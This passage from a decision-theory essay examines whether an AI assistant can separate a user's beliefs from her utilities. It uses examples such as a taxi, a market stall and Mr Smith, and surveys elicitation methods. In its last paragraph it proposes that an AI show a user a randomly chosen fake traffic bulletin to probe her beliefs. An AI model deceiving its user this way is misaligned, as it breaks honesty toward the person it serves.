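| Path and world | P | V | P′ | V′ |
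|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

The left path is better under both descriptions, scoring 0.25 against −0.25 originally and about 0.22 against −0.29 after the transformation. But the transformation changes the traveller's beliefs. Before it, the choice of path was no evidence about which world was actual. Now taking the left path raises the probability of Left World from 1/2 to 2/3, and taking the right path lowers it to 2/7. An observer who knew that the traveller thought the path and the world were independent could rule out every value of c except 0, but the observer cannot learn that the traveller thinks this from preferences alone.

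### A narrower freedom than Savage's

Savage rescaling can multiply each state's probability by a different factor. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation multiplies the probability of a proposition A by c · V(A) + d, which depends only on A's desirability, V(A). Equally desirable propositions therefore keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a flight is equally likely to be early, on time or late, with desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1. Setting c to 1/2 changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Rescaling could make them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, but no value of c can, because "on time" has a desirability of 0 and so always keeps its probability of 1/3.

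The taxi example shows where the extra restriction comes from. Rescaling changed the ring road's value from 70 to 126 with the bridge open and to 14 with it shut. But in Jeffrey's theory the woman also ranks "I take the ring road and the bridge is open" against "I take the ring road and the bridge is shut". If she is indifferent between them, the rescaled description is wrong. Savage's theory doesn't require her to compare these propositions.

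The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation poorly fits a popular explanation of the ambiguity, which is that someone who ignores a possibility may think it unlikely or may just not care much about it. That explanation fits rescaling, which multiplies all the differences in utility within a state by the same factor. In the traveller's case, the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation keeps both worlds at a probability of 1/2, but the difference in desirability between the two paths grows from 2 to 2.67 in Left World and only from 1 to 1.07 in Right World. The traveller's apparent concern about each world therefore changes, while the world's probability doesn't change to compensate.

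The narrower result also requires more than a record of choices, because what people would like to learn can differ from what they would choose. Broome's example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each twin gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you think your twin is 90% likely to do the same as you. Then "I act nicely" has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

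Most people think that a selfish twin should act nastily anyway, because acting nicely is only evidence that the other twin will be nice and doesn't cause it. Broome responds by treating Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good different prospects are, and leaves open how people should choose. An AI that saw you act nastily and inferred that you ranked "I act nastily" above "I act nicely" would then misread your ranking.

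### When the probability is unique

Preferences alone fix the probability if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. A positive c would give a sufficiently bad proposition a negative probability, and a negative c would do the same to a sufficiently good one, so c must be 0. Desirability must be unlimited in both directions, because a suitable transformation can turn a scale that is unlimited in only one into a bounded scale.

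Joyce thinks reasonable people never have preferences that are unlimited in both directions, because of problems like the St Petersburg game. This game offers a prize worth 2 with probability 1/2, a prize worth 4 with probability 1/4, and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Ten years earlier, Broome had argued that unlimited desirability does not cause this problem in Jeffrey's theory. The theory only combines propositions using the probabilities they already have, so nobody can construct the game by attaching chosen probabilities to ever better prizes. But Broome also says it is unclear what is special about such preferences, and that Jeffrey's formal test for them is hard to interpret. An AI could hardly confirm that its user had them, since any finite record of preferences is compatible with limited desirabilities.

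The more practical solution is to treat beliefs as evidence in their own right. Joyce adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the person is in them. If this ranking satisfies a few axioms, and every possible proposition divides into less likely ones, a theorem by the mathematician Villegas shows that exactly one probability function fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions on such a domain must be identical if they put all propositions in the same order.

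In the flight example, a single comparison can be enough to determine c. If the woman considers "on time" and "late" equally likely, then 0.5 × (1 + c) = 0.5 × (1 − c), so c is 0. Learning only that she thinks "on time" is more likely would narrow the range of c but not determine its value.

Joyce argues that decision theory needs this second ranking anyway. If a person's preferences are bounded, she could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still incoherently think both that X is likelier than Y and that not-X is likelier than not-Y. He also rejects the idea that people have only the beliefs their preferences reveal, since a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely. This seems right to me, but it makes the AI's task harder, because the AI then needs evidence about beliefs that does not come from preferences.

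Joyce does not accept that theories with a unique probability have an advantage. Deriving a unique probability requires assuming that for any two events X and Y, there are prospects A and B such that A's outcome if X happens is exactly as desirable as B's outcome if Y happens. There may be no plausible prospects like this when one event is a catastrophe and the other a triumph.

### Agents that are part of the world they model

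Some philosophers prefer Jeffrey's framework for reasons that have little to do with uniqueness. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) want a theory for agents that see themselves as part of the physical world. Their two requirements are *richness*, that the model should include every proposition the agent can consider, including those about her own acts and beliefs, and *austerity*, that it should leave out whatever she thinks impossible.

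Savage's framework has trouble with both. It gives probabilities to states but not to acts, and it makes the agent rank every assignment of outcomes to states, so she might have to evaluate an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's framework, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other, and the agent can leave out causal connections that she thinks absurd. Herrmann and his colleagues also separate the framework from the rule for choosing, so someone who thinks the twins should act nastily can still use Jeffrey's framework.

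Including a person's own acts also creates a difficulty. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, points out that if a person is certain she will take the ring road, Jeffrey's formula gives that act the same desirability as the tautology and leaves the desirability of taking the bridge undefined. She then can't compare the options she has rejected. Joyce fixes this by using probabilities that remain defined when a person supposes something she is certain is false.

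London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, rely on the fact that propositions can always be divided into more specific ones. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and dividing it looks like a pure conflict until they reflect and realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The act "divide the orange" splits into more specific acts, one of which suits them both. Jeffrey's framework can already represent these acts, whereas a model with a fixed list of outcomes would need new outcomes. London and Mohseni describe the probability and utility as unique apart from their scales and the zero of utility, but under Bolker's theorem that is true only when c has to be 0.

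## When does the ambiguity change what the AI does?

The ambiguity does not affect an AI that follows a person's own ranking of the options, because every probability–utility pair that fits her preferences gives the same ranking. It can affect an AI that uses the substitution rule, because the utility the AI keeps fits her preferences only when paired with the probability it drops. The calculations below apply Savage's and Bolker's uniqueness results directly and do not come from a published study.

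### Umbrellas or ice cream

A woman with a market stall is deciding what to sell tomorrow. Umbrellas will earn her 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Ice cream will earn her nothing if it rains and 12 if it stays dry. She prefers ice cream, and two pairs of beliefs and utilities fit her preferences equally well. In one, she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, and her utility equals her earnings. In the other, she thinks rain has a probability of 1/5, and her utility is 2.5 times her earnings if it rains and 0.625 times her earnings if it doesn't, so money matters four times as much to her on wet days.

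An AI orders her stock, and its own probability of rain is 0.4.

| Probabilities | Utilities | Umbrellas | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers, rain 1/2 | equal to earnings | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |
| Hers, rain 1/5 | rescaled | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 |
| The AI's, rain 0.4 | equal to earnings | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 |
| The AI's, rain 0.4 | rescaled | 0.4 × 25 = 10 | 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 |

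By her own probabilities, ice cream beats umbrellas 6 to 5 under either pair. Once the AI substitutes its own probabilities, the pairs lead to different orders. The AI orders ice cream if she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, because its own estimate is lower, and umbrellas if she thinks it has a probability of 1/5, because its own estimate is higher.

A small rearrangement shows where the disagreement comes from. Let q be the probability that the AI attributes to her, vₛ the matching utility in state s, and Q the AI's own probability. The AI's score for an act a is then

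Σₛ Q(s) · vₛ(a(s)) = Σₛ [Q(s) / q(s)] · q(s) · vₛ(a(s))

Her preferences determine the products q(s) · vₛ(a(s)), which are 5 in rain and 0 in dry weather for umbrellas, and 0 in rain and 6 in dry weather for ice cream. The AI multiplies each product by the ratio of its probability to hers. If her probability of rain is 1/2, the ratios are 0.8 for rain and 1.2 for dry weather. If her probability is 1/5, the ratios are 2 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather. The AI orders umbrellas whenever it attributes to her a probability of rain below 5/14, or about 0.36.

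A designer could avoid the reversal by always using the pair in which money has the same value in every state, but that pair depends on the currency. In the example with dollars and yen, a woman was indifferent between three tickets that each paid $1 under a different exchange rate. Suppose an AI buys one of these tickets for her and assigns probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 to rates of 100, 125 and 150 yen to the dollar. If dollars have constant value, it should buy the first ticket, which is most likely to pay. If yen have constant value, it should buy the third, because the tickets pay 37, 41.25 and 45 yen on average.

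### A reversal in Jeffrey's theory

The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation can also reverse the AI's choice. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train, which arrives on time, or a route with a tight connection, which gets her there early if she makes it and late if she misses it. She gives equal probabilities to "connection and early", "direct and on time" and "connection and late", and their desirabilities are 1, 0 and −1 respectively, so she is indifferent between the two routes.

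Setting c to 1/2, as in the earlier examples, changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and the desirabilities to 2/3, 0 and −2. She is still indifferent, but her probability of making the connection if she tries it has risen from 1/2 to 3/4.

An AI with better data gives her a 60% chance of making it. Under the original pair, the connection scores

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

which beats the direct train's 0. Under the transformed pair, it scores

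0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4

and the direct train is better. The AI has again corrected her upward under one pair and downward under the other.

For any c, the AI books the connection if it puts the probability of making it above (1 + c)/2. If arriving early and arriving late are her best and worst prospects, c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the threshold can be anything between 0 and 1. Most people have more at stake than a train journey. If her best prospect has a desirability of 10 and her worst has −10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. A 60% chance is then good enough under every pair. The transformation therefore matters little in minor decisions if the person has much more to gain and to lose elsewhere. If her worst prospect has a desirability of −10 but her best is still arriving early, the threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.55.

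Savage rescaling has no such limit. The AI can benefit from this limit only if it knows how the traveller ranks propositions, including ones she could never choose between.

### When the AI is certain of the state

The ambiguity is harmless if the AI knows which state is actual. Suppose it gives state s a probability of 1. Under a pair with probability q, its score for an act a is

vₛ(a(s)) = (pₛ/qₛ) · u(a(s))

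The factor pₛ/qₛ is positive and the same for every act, so every pair ranks the acts in the same order. If the AI knows that it will rain, umbrellas score 10 or 25, depending on the pair, and ice cream scores 0. In Jeffrey's theory, the AI compares propositions of the form "a and s", and the transformation preserves their order.

The most persuasive examples of the substitution rule are of this kind. The household robot knows that the apple is in the refrigerator, and the AI in the discussion of *Policy Alignment* knows the winning lottery numbers. These examples show that an AI should sometimes act on knowledge its user lacks, but they don't test whether it can tell her beliefs from her values.

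The proof requires the stallholder's preferences to contain some information about state s. If her choices don't depend on what she earns when it rains, an AI that knows it will rain can't infer from those choices what to order.

Near certainty helps, but it isn't quite enough either. If the AI's probability of rain is 0.99, it still orders ice cream under any pair in which money matters to her more than 82.5 times as much on dry days as on wet ones. Anyone who knows her at all could probably rule out such a pair.

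The taxi's decision is also fairly safe, even though its software gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of being open. Under the substitution rule, the taxi takes the bridge only if the woman's own probability that it is open is below about 0.49. A probability that low fits her preferences only if the same differences between outcomes matter more than nine times as much to her when the bridge is open as when it is shut, which is hard to believe about a trip to the airport.

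### When one option is at least as good in every state

The AI can also ignore the ambiguity if one act is at least as good as the other whatever the state. Suppose u(a(s)) ≥ u(b(s)) for every s. Under any pair, a's score minus b's score is

Σₛ Q(s) · (pₛ/qₛ) · [u(a(s)) − u(b(s))]

None of these terms is negative, so b never scores higher than a. If the stallholder could sell raincoats that earn 11 in the rain and 1 in dry weather, the AI should prefer them to umbrellas under every pair and every forecast. The AI would still have to choose between raincoats and ice cream.

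If the AI has only her choices between acts as evidence, and its probabilities are fixed, there are no other safe cases. Suppose a is better in state 1, b is better in state 2, and the AI considers both states possible. The ratio Q(1)/q₁ grows without limit as q₁ approaches zero, so some pair makes a win, and likewise some other pair makes b win as q₂ approaches zero. The AI's choice is therefore the same under every pair only if one act is at least as good in every state the AI considers possible. Certainty is the special case in which there is only one such state.

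Jeffrey's theory lets the AI safely make more choices, because the transformation never changes the order of desirabilities. The AI can choose an act if, for every level of desirability, the act is at least as likely as its rival to reach that level. For example, if success and failure are worth the same on both routes, a connection that the traveller has a 70% chance of making is better than one with a 60% chance for every value of c.

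This argument fails for Savage rescaling. Suppose umbrellas earn 10 only in the rain and sunhats earn 10 only in dry weather. With a 0.4 chance of rain, sunhats are more likely to earn the 10. But under the pair in which she gives rain a probability of 1/5, umbrellas score higher, with 0.4 × 25 = 10 against 0.6 × 6.25 = 3.75 for sunhats.

### When the AI only has more evidence

The most important harmless case for AI assistants is when the AI disagrees with the person only because it has seen something she hasn't. Suppose the taxi would share the woman's view of the bridge if it hadn't received the closure notice, and that they agree on how reliable such notices are. Let Lₛ be the *likelihood* of the notice in state s, which is the probability that the notice arrives if s is the actual state.

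If the taxi attributes the probabilities q to her, Bayes' rule gives state s a new probability of qₛLₛ/N. Here N is the sum of qₛLₛ over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The score for an act a is then

Σₛ (qₛLₛ/N) · (pₛ/qₛ) · u(a(s)) = (1/N) · Σₛ pₛ · Lₛ · u(a(s))

The qₛ cancels in every term. N still depends on q but is the same for every act, so it can't change the ranking.

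The taxi example shows the cancellation in numbers. The notice arrives on 90% of days when the bridge is shut and on 5% of days when it is open. The two columns use the original pair and the rescaled pair from the discussion of Savage's theorem.

| | Her prior for open is 0.9 | Her prior for open is 0.5, rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of open after the notice | 1/3 | 1/19 |
| Take the bridge | 1/3 × 100 = 33.3 | 1/19 × 180 = 9.5 |
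| Take the ring road | 70 | 1/19 × 126 + 18/19 × 14 = 19.9 |

The pairs give very different probabilities that the bridge is open, but under both of them the ring road scores 2.1 times as much as the bridge. Her preferences determine the products of probability and utility, and the taxi can multiply these by the likelihoods without choosing between the pairs. The bridge then scores 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, and the ring road scores 63 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.9 = 9.45.

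In Jeffrey's theory the result follows at once, because the transformation also preserves her ranking after news.

A reader who replied to Demski suggested that probabilities must really differ from utilities, since new information changes probabilities but not idealised utilities. The cancellation works because of this difference. But we can't use it to tell which pair of probabilities and utilities is hers, because the same evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor under both pairs.

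In the market stall example, the AI announced a final probability of 0.4 for rain. If the stallholder started at 1/2, moving her to 0.4 has the same effect as evidence that favours dry weather by 3 to 2. If she started at 1/5, it has the same effect as evidence that favours rain by 8 to 3. If the AI instead reports that the barometer has fallen, which happens three times as often before rain as before dry weather, umbrellas beat ice cream by 15 to 6 under every pair. An AI can therefore add evidence to a person's prior without knowing what the prior is, but the effect of replacing her prior depends on what it was.

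The likelihoods don't even have to be hers. If the woman in the taxi distrusts closure notices but the service's records show that they are reliable, her likelihoods lead to the bridge and those from the records lead to the ring road, and each answer is the same under every pair. The taxi still has to decide whose view of the service to use, but it can do that without separating her beliefs from her values. The likelihoods must come from facts about the evidence, such as the service's record, because an AI that worked them out by dividing its own probabilities by hers would bring the ambiguity back.

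### When the AI can affect the state

These proofs for Savage's framework assume that the AI's act does not affect which state occurs. The case of the downhearted Mr Smith illustrates what happens when it does. He gives his wife an even chance of surviving her operation and would value money half as much if she died, but his bets would be the same if he gave her a 2/3 chance and valued money equally whether she lived or died.

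Suppose he has $100, and an AI can spend $1 of it on a drug that doubles the odds that his wife survives. With his actual beliefs and values, the drug raises his expected utility from 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 to 2/3 × 99 + 1/3 × 49.5 = 82.5. Under the other pair, only money counts, and the drug lowers his expected utility from 100 to 99, so an AI that used this pair would refuse to buy it. His bets never show whether he wants her to live or die. A full Jeffrey ranking would avoid this mistake because it would rank "my wife lives" above "my wife dies".

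The proof about evidence fails at the step involving N, because N can now differ from act to act. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* derives the general form of this factor and describes a consequence for insurance. An insurer may use the wrong probabilities and utilities and still represent a customer's current preferences correctly, but then mispredict the customer's preferences when new information arrives. The insurer could then offer a new policy that the customer would accept but that fails to motivate the precautions the insurer is counting on.

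Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, find a similar problem with incentive contracts. When the contract's writer relies on probabilities and utilities that the standard model implies but that are not the other party's real ones, the contract can lead the other party to act against the writer's interests.

### How real disagreements fit these cases

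Medicine has a procedure much like the substitution rule. In *Helping Patients and Physicians Reach Individualized Medical Decisions*, Karni, Leshno and Rapaport have the doctor describe the possible outcomes and assess the risks of each treatment, while the patient says how much each outcome matters to them. They apply the procedure to prenatal testing.

Suppose an AI tried to skip the patient's part by inferring her values from an earlier decision to refuse an invasive test. Let the information from the test be worth 1 to her. She may have thought the test had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a miscarriage and counted a miscarriage as a loss of 100. Or she may have thought the chance was 1 in 500 and counted a miscarriage as a loss of 1,000. Either way, she expected a loss of 2, more than the information was worth to her, so she refused.

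If the doctor's figure is 1 in 500, the expected loss falls to 0.2 under the first description, and the AI recommends the test. Under the second, the loss stays at 2, and the AI advises against the test. None of the harmless cases applies, because nobody knows whether she will miscarry, each option is better in one respect, and the AI is replacing her estimate of the risk. Karni and colleagues avoid the problem by getting the values from the patient herself.

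Many everyday disagreements are closer to the case of extra evidence. A closure notice, a blood test or a bank statement is specific information, and people often have a fair idea of how reliable it is. It is harder to establish whether the AI and the person would agree without it. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So if the woman and her taxi each announced a probability for the bridge, took full account of the other's announcement and still disagreed, evidence alone could not explain the difference.

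A large language model's probabilities are a difficult case because they come from training on a huge amount of text, and nobody can divide them into a prior that the user shares and a list of evidence with agreed likelihoods. The model can often cite a document and estimate how reliable such documents are. But when it only gives a probability, such as 40%, the user's prior matters again.

In an example from Demski that fits none of the harmless cases, an AI judges from its evidence that a plan is very likely to do good, humans think it is very likely to do harm, and there is no time to test who is right. Demski uses this example to argue against the substitution rule even when the AI knows the human utility function exactly. If the AI has to infer that function from human choices, two AIs with the same evidence and the same probabilities could reach opposite decisions about the plan.

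## What extra evidence could separate beliefs from utilities?

To separate a person's beliefs from her utilities, an AI needs evidence that would differ depending on which of the rival probability–utility pairs is correct. If she maximises expected utility, her bets on events beyond her control do not provide this evidence on their own. Economists and philosophers have proposed several other sources, such as the precautions people take and what they say they believe when asked, but each requires an extra assumption.

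Many of these proposals rely on the same algebra. Let pₛ be the person's real probability for state s. A rival description multiplies pₛ by a positive factor rₛ and divides her utilities in that state by rₛ. The rival probabilities must add up to 1:

Σₛ rₛ · pₛ = 1

With two states, this is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. If the observer also sees her choose when her probabilities are different but her utilities are the same, the same factors must rescale both sets of probabilities, which gives a second equation. Because the two sets differ, the only solution is r₁ = r₂ = 1, so no rival remains.

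The downhearted Mr Smith is a good test case. He thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, and he would value money half as much if she died. In the rival pair, her chance of survival is 2/3, so the factors are 4/3 for survival and 2/3 for death.

### Choices that affect the state

In 1961 Drèze suggested looking at choices that let a person influence which state occurs. Economists call such influence *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a customer with full cover may take less care.

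Suppose Mr Smith can buy the drug from the earlier example, which raises his wife's chance of surviving from 1/2 to 2/3. A dollar that he keeps whether she lives or dies is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to him without the drug, and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 5/6 with it. He is therefore indifferent between $100 without the drug and $90 with it. The rival description can't explain this, because multiplying his new probabilities by its factors gives 2/3 × 4/3 = 8/9 and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, which add up to 10/9 instead of 1.

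One such purchase would not be enough. A man who valued money equally in both states might also pay $10 for the drug, simply because he wanted his wife to live. But he would still pay $10 if he had $200, whereas Mr Smith would pay $20. The observer has to see how the price Mr Smith accepts changes with the money at stake.

Baccelli gives a general version of the argument. Let p_f(s) be the person's probability for state s if she chooses act f. The value of f is then

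Σₛ p_f(s) · u(f(s))

A rival has to use the same factors for every act. If there are n states and her acts produce n *linearly independent* sets of probabilities (none is a weighted sum of the others), the n equations hold only when every factor is 1.

Baccelli illustrates the condition with three states. In the first example, a rival survives.

| Act | Her probabilities | Rival probabilities, with factors 2, 1 and 2/3 |
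|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Third | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

Her second set of probabilities is the average of the other two, so it adds no new equation. In the second example, Baccelli keeps the first set and replaces the others with (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5). These three sets are linearly independent, so no rival is left. The old factors would turn the new second set into numbers that add up to about 1.54 instead of 1.

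The proof assumes that utility does not vary with the act. If it could vary, the observer could choose different factors for each act, and the ambiguity would return. The assumption is doubtful when influencing the state takes effort. A woman who refuses a strict diet may think it would do little for her heart, or she may just hate the food. Baccelli sets this problem aside by assuming that every way of exerting influence is equally burdensome.

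*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, by the economist Edi Karni, allows for people's efforts to change their risks. In one of its examples, a person gets the result of a cholesterol test and then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. Suppose one policy pays exactly enough to leave her as well off after a heart attack as without one. While she holds it, she has no reason to reduce her risk, so she ranks diets only by how unpleasant they are, whatever the test result. An observer who sees this pattern can identify the policy as a *constant-utility bet*. It can replace Savage's constant acts, and its constant value is inferred from her choices rather than assumed by convention. The method can't work if no payment would make up for the bad outcome.

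Influence can also mislead an observer. In an example Baccelli takes from Drèze, someone offers an archer $100 if he misses a target. He can miss on purpose, so his eagerness to accept shows little about how good a shot he thinks he is. Baccelli also objects that the method does not cover cases like the original one, in which Mr Smith has no influence over the operation.

An AI with access to someone's calendar and purchases would see plenty of relevant choices. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) gives the example of a traveller who changes her chances of survival by cancelling a flight in bad weather and going by land. But the method provides least evidence about things the user can't influence, such as a share price or whether a bridge is already shut. The AI usually has better information than the user about these things, so the substitution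 rule would be most useful there.

### Choices with stipulated probabilities

A second approach is to tell the person what probabilities to assume. Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed this in 1983. The observer records the person's real choices and then asks what she would choose if the states had specified probabilities.

Suppose Mr Smith is asked to imagine that his wife's chance of surviving is exactly 1/2, and he is indifferent between getting $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. A dollar is then worth half as much to him if she dies. His real bets show that the product of probability and utility for a dollar is twice as large if she lives. Dividing out the utilities leaves equal probabilities, so he believes she has an even chance of surviving.

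Karni and Schmeidler's theorem generalizes this. Let w(x, s) be the value of prize x in state s inferred from a person's real choices, and let u(x, s) be its utility inferred from her hypothetical choices. After the observer resets the zeros of the two scales, w(x, s) = c(s) · u(x, s) for some number c(s). Her probability for state s is c(s) divided by the sum of c over all states.

This works only if her hypothetical choices rank the prizes within each state the same way her real choices do. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later note that generalises the theorem, keeps this requirement.

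The method can also help with the devastated husband, who cares about nothing if his wife dies and therefore bets as though her death were impossible. The observer can stipulate that her death is possible and ask again. If he still doesn't care what he gets if she dies, his indifference comes from his values. If he does care, he must think she cannot die. Baccelli points out that when the indifference comes from his values, the observer still can't find his probability for her death, but at least knows that it is missing.

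The full theorem needs stranger comparisons than the one about $50 and $100. Karni and Schmeidler's example is a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or on television. We can easily ask what she would do if the chance of rain were 15%. But their theory also requires her to compare watching in the stadium in the rain with watching at home in sunshine. They admit that it is hard to imagine a real situation with this choice. Baccelli objects that a person acts on one set of beliefs at a time, so she never chooses between prospects that assume conflicting beliefs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's 1990 theorem also relies on comparisons between different states.

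Peter Fishburn had tried a related approach in 1973, using comparisons between acts conditional on different events. His theorem requires that, when two events can't both happen, a person doesn't prefer every outcome under one to every outcome under the other. Karni and Schmeidler reject this requirement because it conflicts with applications such as life insurance, where a person may prefer every outcome in which she lives to every outcome in which she dies.

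An AI could easily obtain hypothetical choices, since a chatbot can ask about them in ordinary conversation, but people may not accept the probabilities they are told to assume. Suppose the AI tells Mr Smith to assume a 4/5 chance of survival, but he goes on using his own estimate of 1/2. Because his answers then match his real bets, the AI wrongly concludes that he believes 4/5, and it attributes the whole difference between 4/5 and the odds at which he bets to his utilities. The AI could catch this error by repeating the questions with a different number and checking whether its estimate of his belief changes too.

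### Choices that vary with information

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, uses repeated choices by someone who receives new information each time. The theory's two main assumptions are that the person updates by Bayes' rule and that news changes her beliefs but not her tastes (UC Irvine, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, 2016, abstract of a talk by Lu).

The umbrella example shows how this can help. The stallholder's probability of rain is 1/2 under the first pair and 1/5 under the second. Suppose she now hears a forecast each morning, and it predicts rain on half of all mornings. An observer works out her probabilities from what she stocks before and after the forecast.

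| Her probability of rain | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After a wet forecast | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After a dry forecast | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Average after the forecast | 0.50 | 0.28 |

If she follows Bayes' rule, the average of her probabilities after the forecast, weighted by how often she expects each forecast, must equal her probability before it. Otherwise she would already know which way she was likely to change her mind. The first pair passes this test, but the second fails because her average probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.28 after the forecast.

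The algebra is the same as for moral hazard. Each forecast gives her a new set of probabilities, and the averages match only if multiplying each set by the rival's factors gives numbers that add up to 1. If there are as many linearly independent sets as states, all the factors must be 1.

The second pair could still be correct if she expected wet forecasts on only 32% of mornings, so the method needs her expectations to match the observed frequencies. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) notes that Lu's method uses the frequency of observed choices in place of the probabilities of the signals. The method still works if the stallholder is wrong about what a wet forecast means, but not if she is wrong about how often she will hear one.

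Just watching her learn that some states are impossible does not help. If she looks outside and sees that it is dry, both pairs drop the rain terms and give the same ranking, as Karni and Schmeidler showed for any observed event. A single piece of news doesn't show how often she expected to receive it, so there is no average to check. If she looked outside every morning, the averaging rule would imply that her probability of rain equals the share of wet mornings, but only because we assume she knows the true frequency.

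Lu proves that, to separate beliefs from utilities, the observer needs choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, or choices under a single source whose reliability the observer already knows. Lu suggests using this to study biases in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where one person makes many similar decisions. An AI could collect such data on routine matters, such as a commuter's choice of route after each traffic report. Tsakas points out that this isn't possible for a one-off event, such as an election or a particular patient's operation.

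### Reports and paid forecasts

The most obvious way to learn what someone believes is to ask. Baccelli explains that economists prefer to infer beliefs from bets, partly to make sure they identify the beliefs the person will act on. Researchers often compromise by paying people for accurate forecasts.

A common payment scheme is the *quadratic scoring rule*. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r for an event. She receives $100 minus 100 × (1 − r)² if the event happens, and $100 minus 100 × r² if it does not. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, she does best by reporting her real probability. Tsakas shows that she doesn't if the value of money depends on the event. Her best report then satisfies

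r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [value of a dollar if the event happens / value of a dollar if it does not]

Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, but a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives, so his best report is a 2/3 chance that she lives. The scoring rule gives the same wrong answer as his bets, because choosing a report is choosing one bet from a list.

This can happen even to someone who has no feelings about the event. Suppose a trader will have $200,000 if a merger goes ahead and $100,000 if it fails, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. An extra dollar is worth half as much to her if the merger goes ahead as it is if the merger fails. If she thinks the chances are even and the payments for her forecast are small, she does best to report a probability of about 1/3 that the merger will go ahead. An elicitor who can't see her investments will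 think she expects it to fail. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem of outside stakes in 1988.

The distortion matters for research on wishful thinking. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their own skill and the chances of political events they like. Tsakas warns that scoring rules could produce part of this effect, since people may value money more when things have gone well.

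Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed two remedies in 1999. The first uses payments so large that outside stakes hardly matter, but such payments are either very expensive or hypothetical. The second measures the stakes before the beliefs. Tsakas objects that the second remedy needs a lot of data and applies only to stakes that amount to a hidden payment, so it would miss a stake such as a husband's love for his wife.

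Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a different event. In his example, a man is paralysed by a serious illness, and a researcher wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. The man enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed.

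She can answer these honestly for money. The first payment is due only if he recovers, so the value of money in that state affects all her possible answers equally. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took. Suppose she answers 0.80 and 0.40, and let x be her overall probability that he recovers. Since she knows that his chance of receiving the drug is 0.50,

0.80 · x + 0.40 · (1 − x) = 0.50

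so x is 0.25. The rest follows by multiplication.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |

If he gets the placebo, his chance of recovering is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial.

Tsakas calls the trial a *proxy* and compares it to an instrumental variable, which economists use when they cannot measure a cause cleanly. A proxy must meet four conditions, and the person's choices can test only the last. She must have no stake in the proxy once she knows the state, she must accept its stated chances, and some result of it (here, the placebo) must leave her original belief unchanged. Finally, her answers for the different states must be linearly independent, which with two states just means that the two answers differ.

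The result can be sensitive to small errors. If the wife privately thought the chance of receiving the drug was 55% and gave the same two answers, the probability she actually assigned to recovery would be about 0.17 instead of 0.10. Researchers who distrust this proxy can choose another. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery, or a prediction from a doctor who may be an expert or a charlatan.

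An AI could build a proxy like the last one from its own messages. It could toss a coin to decide whether to show its user a real traffic bulletin or a made-up one. It could then ask her how likely she would think it was that the bulletin was real if the bridge turned out to be open, and how likely if it turned out to be shut. This would be a strange thing to do on a trip to the airport, but it might be worth the trouble for an important decision.

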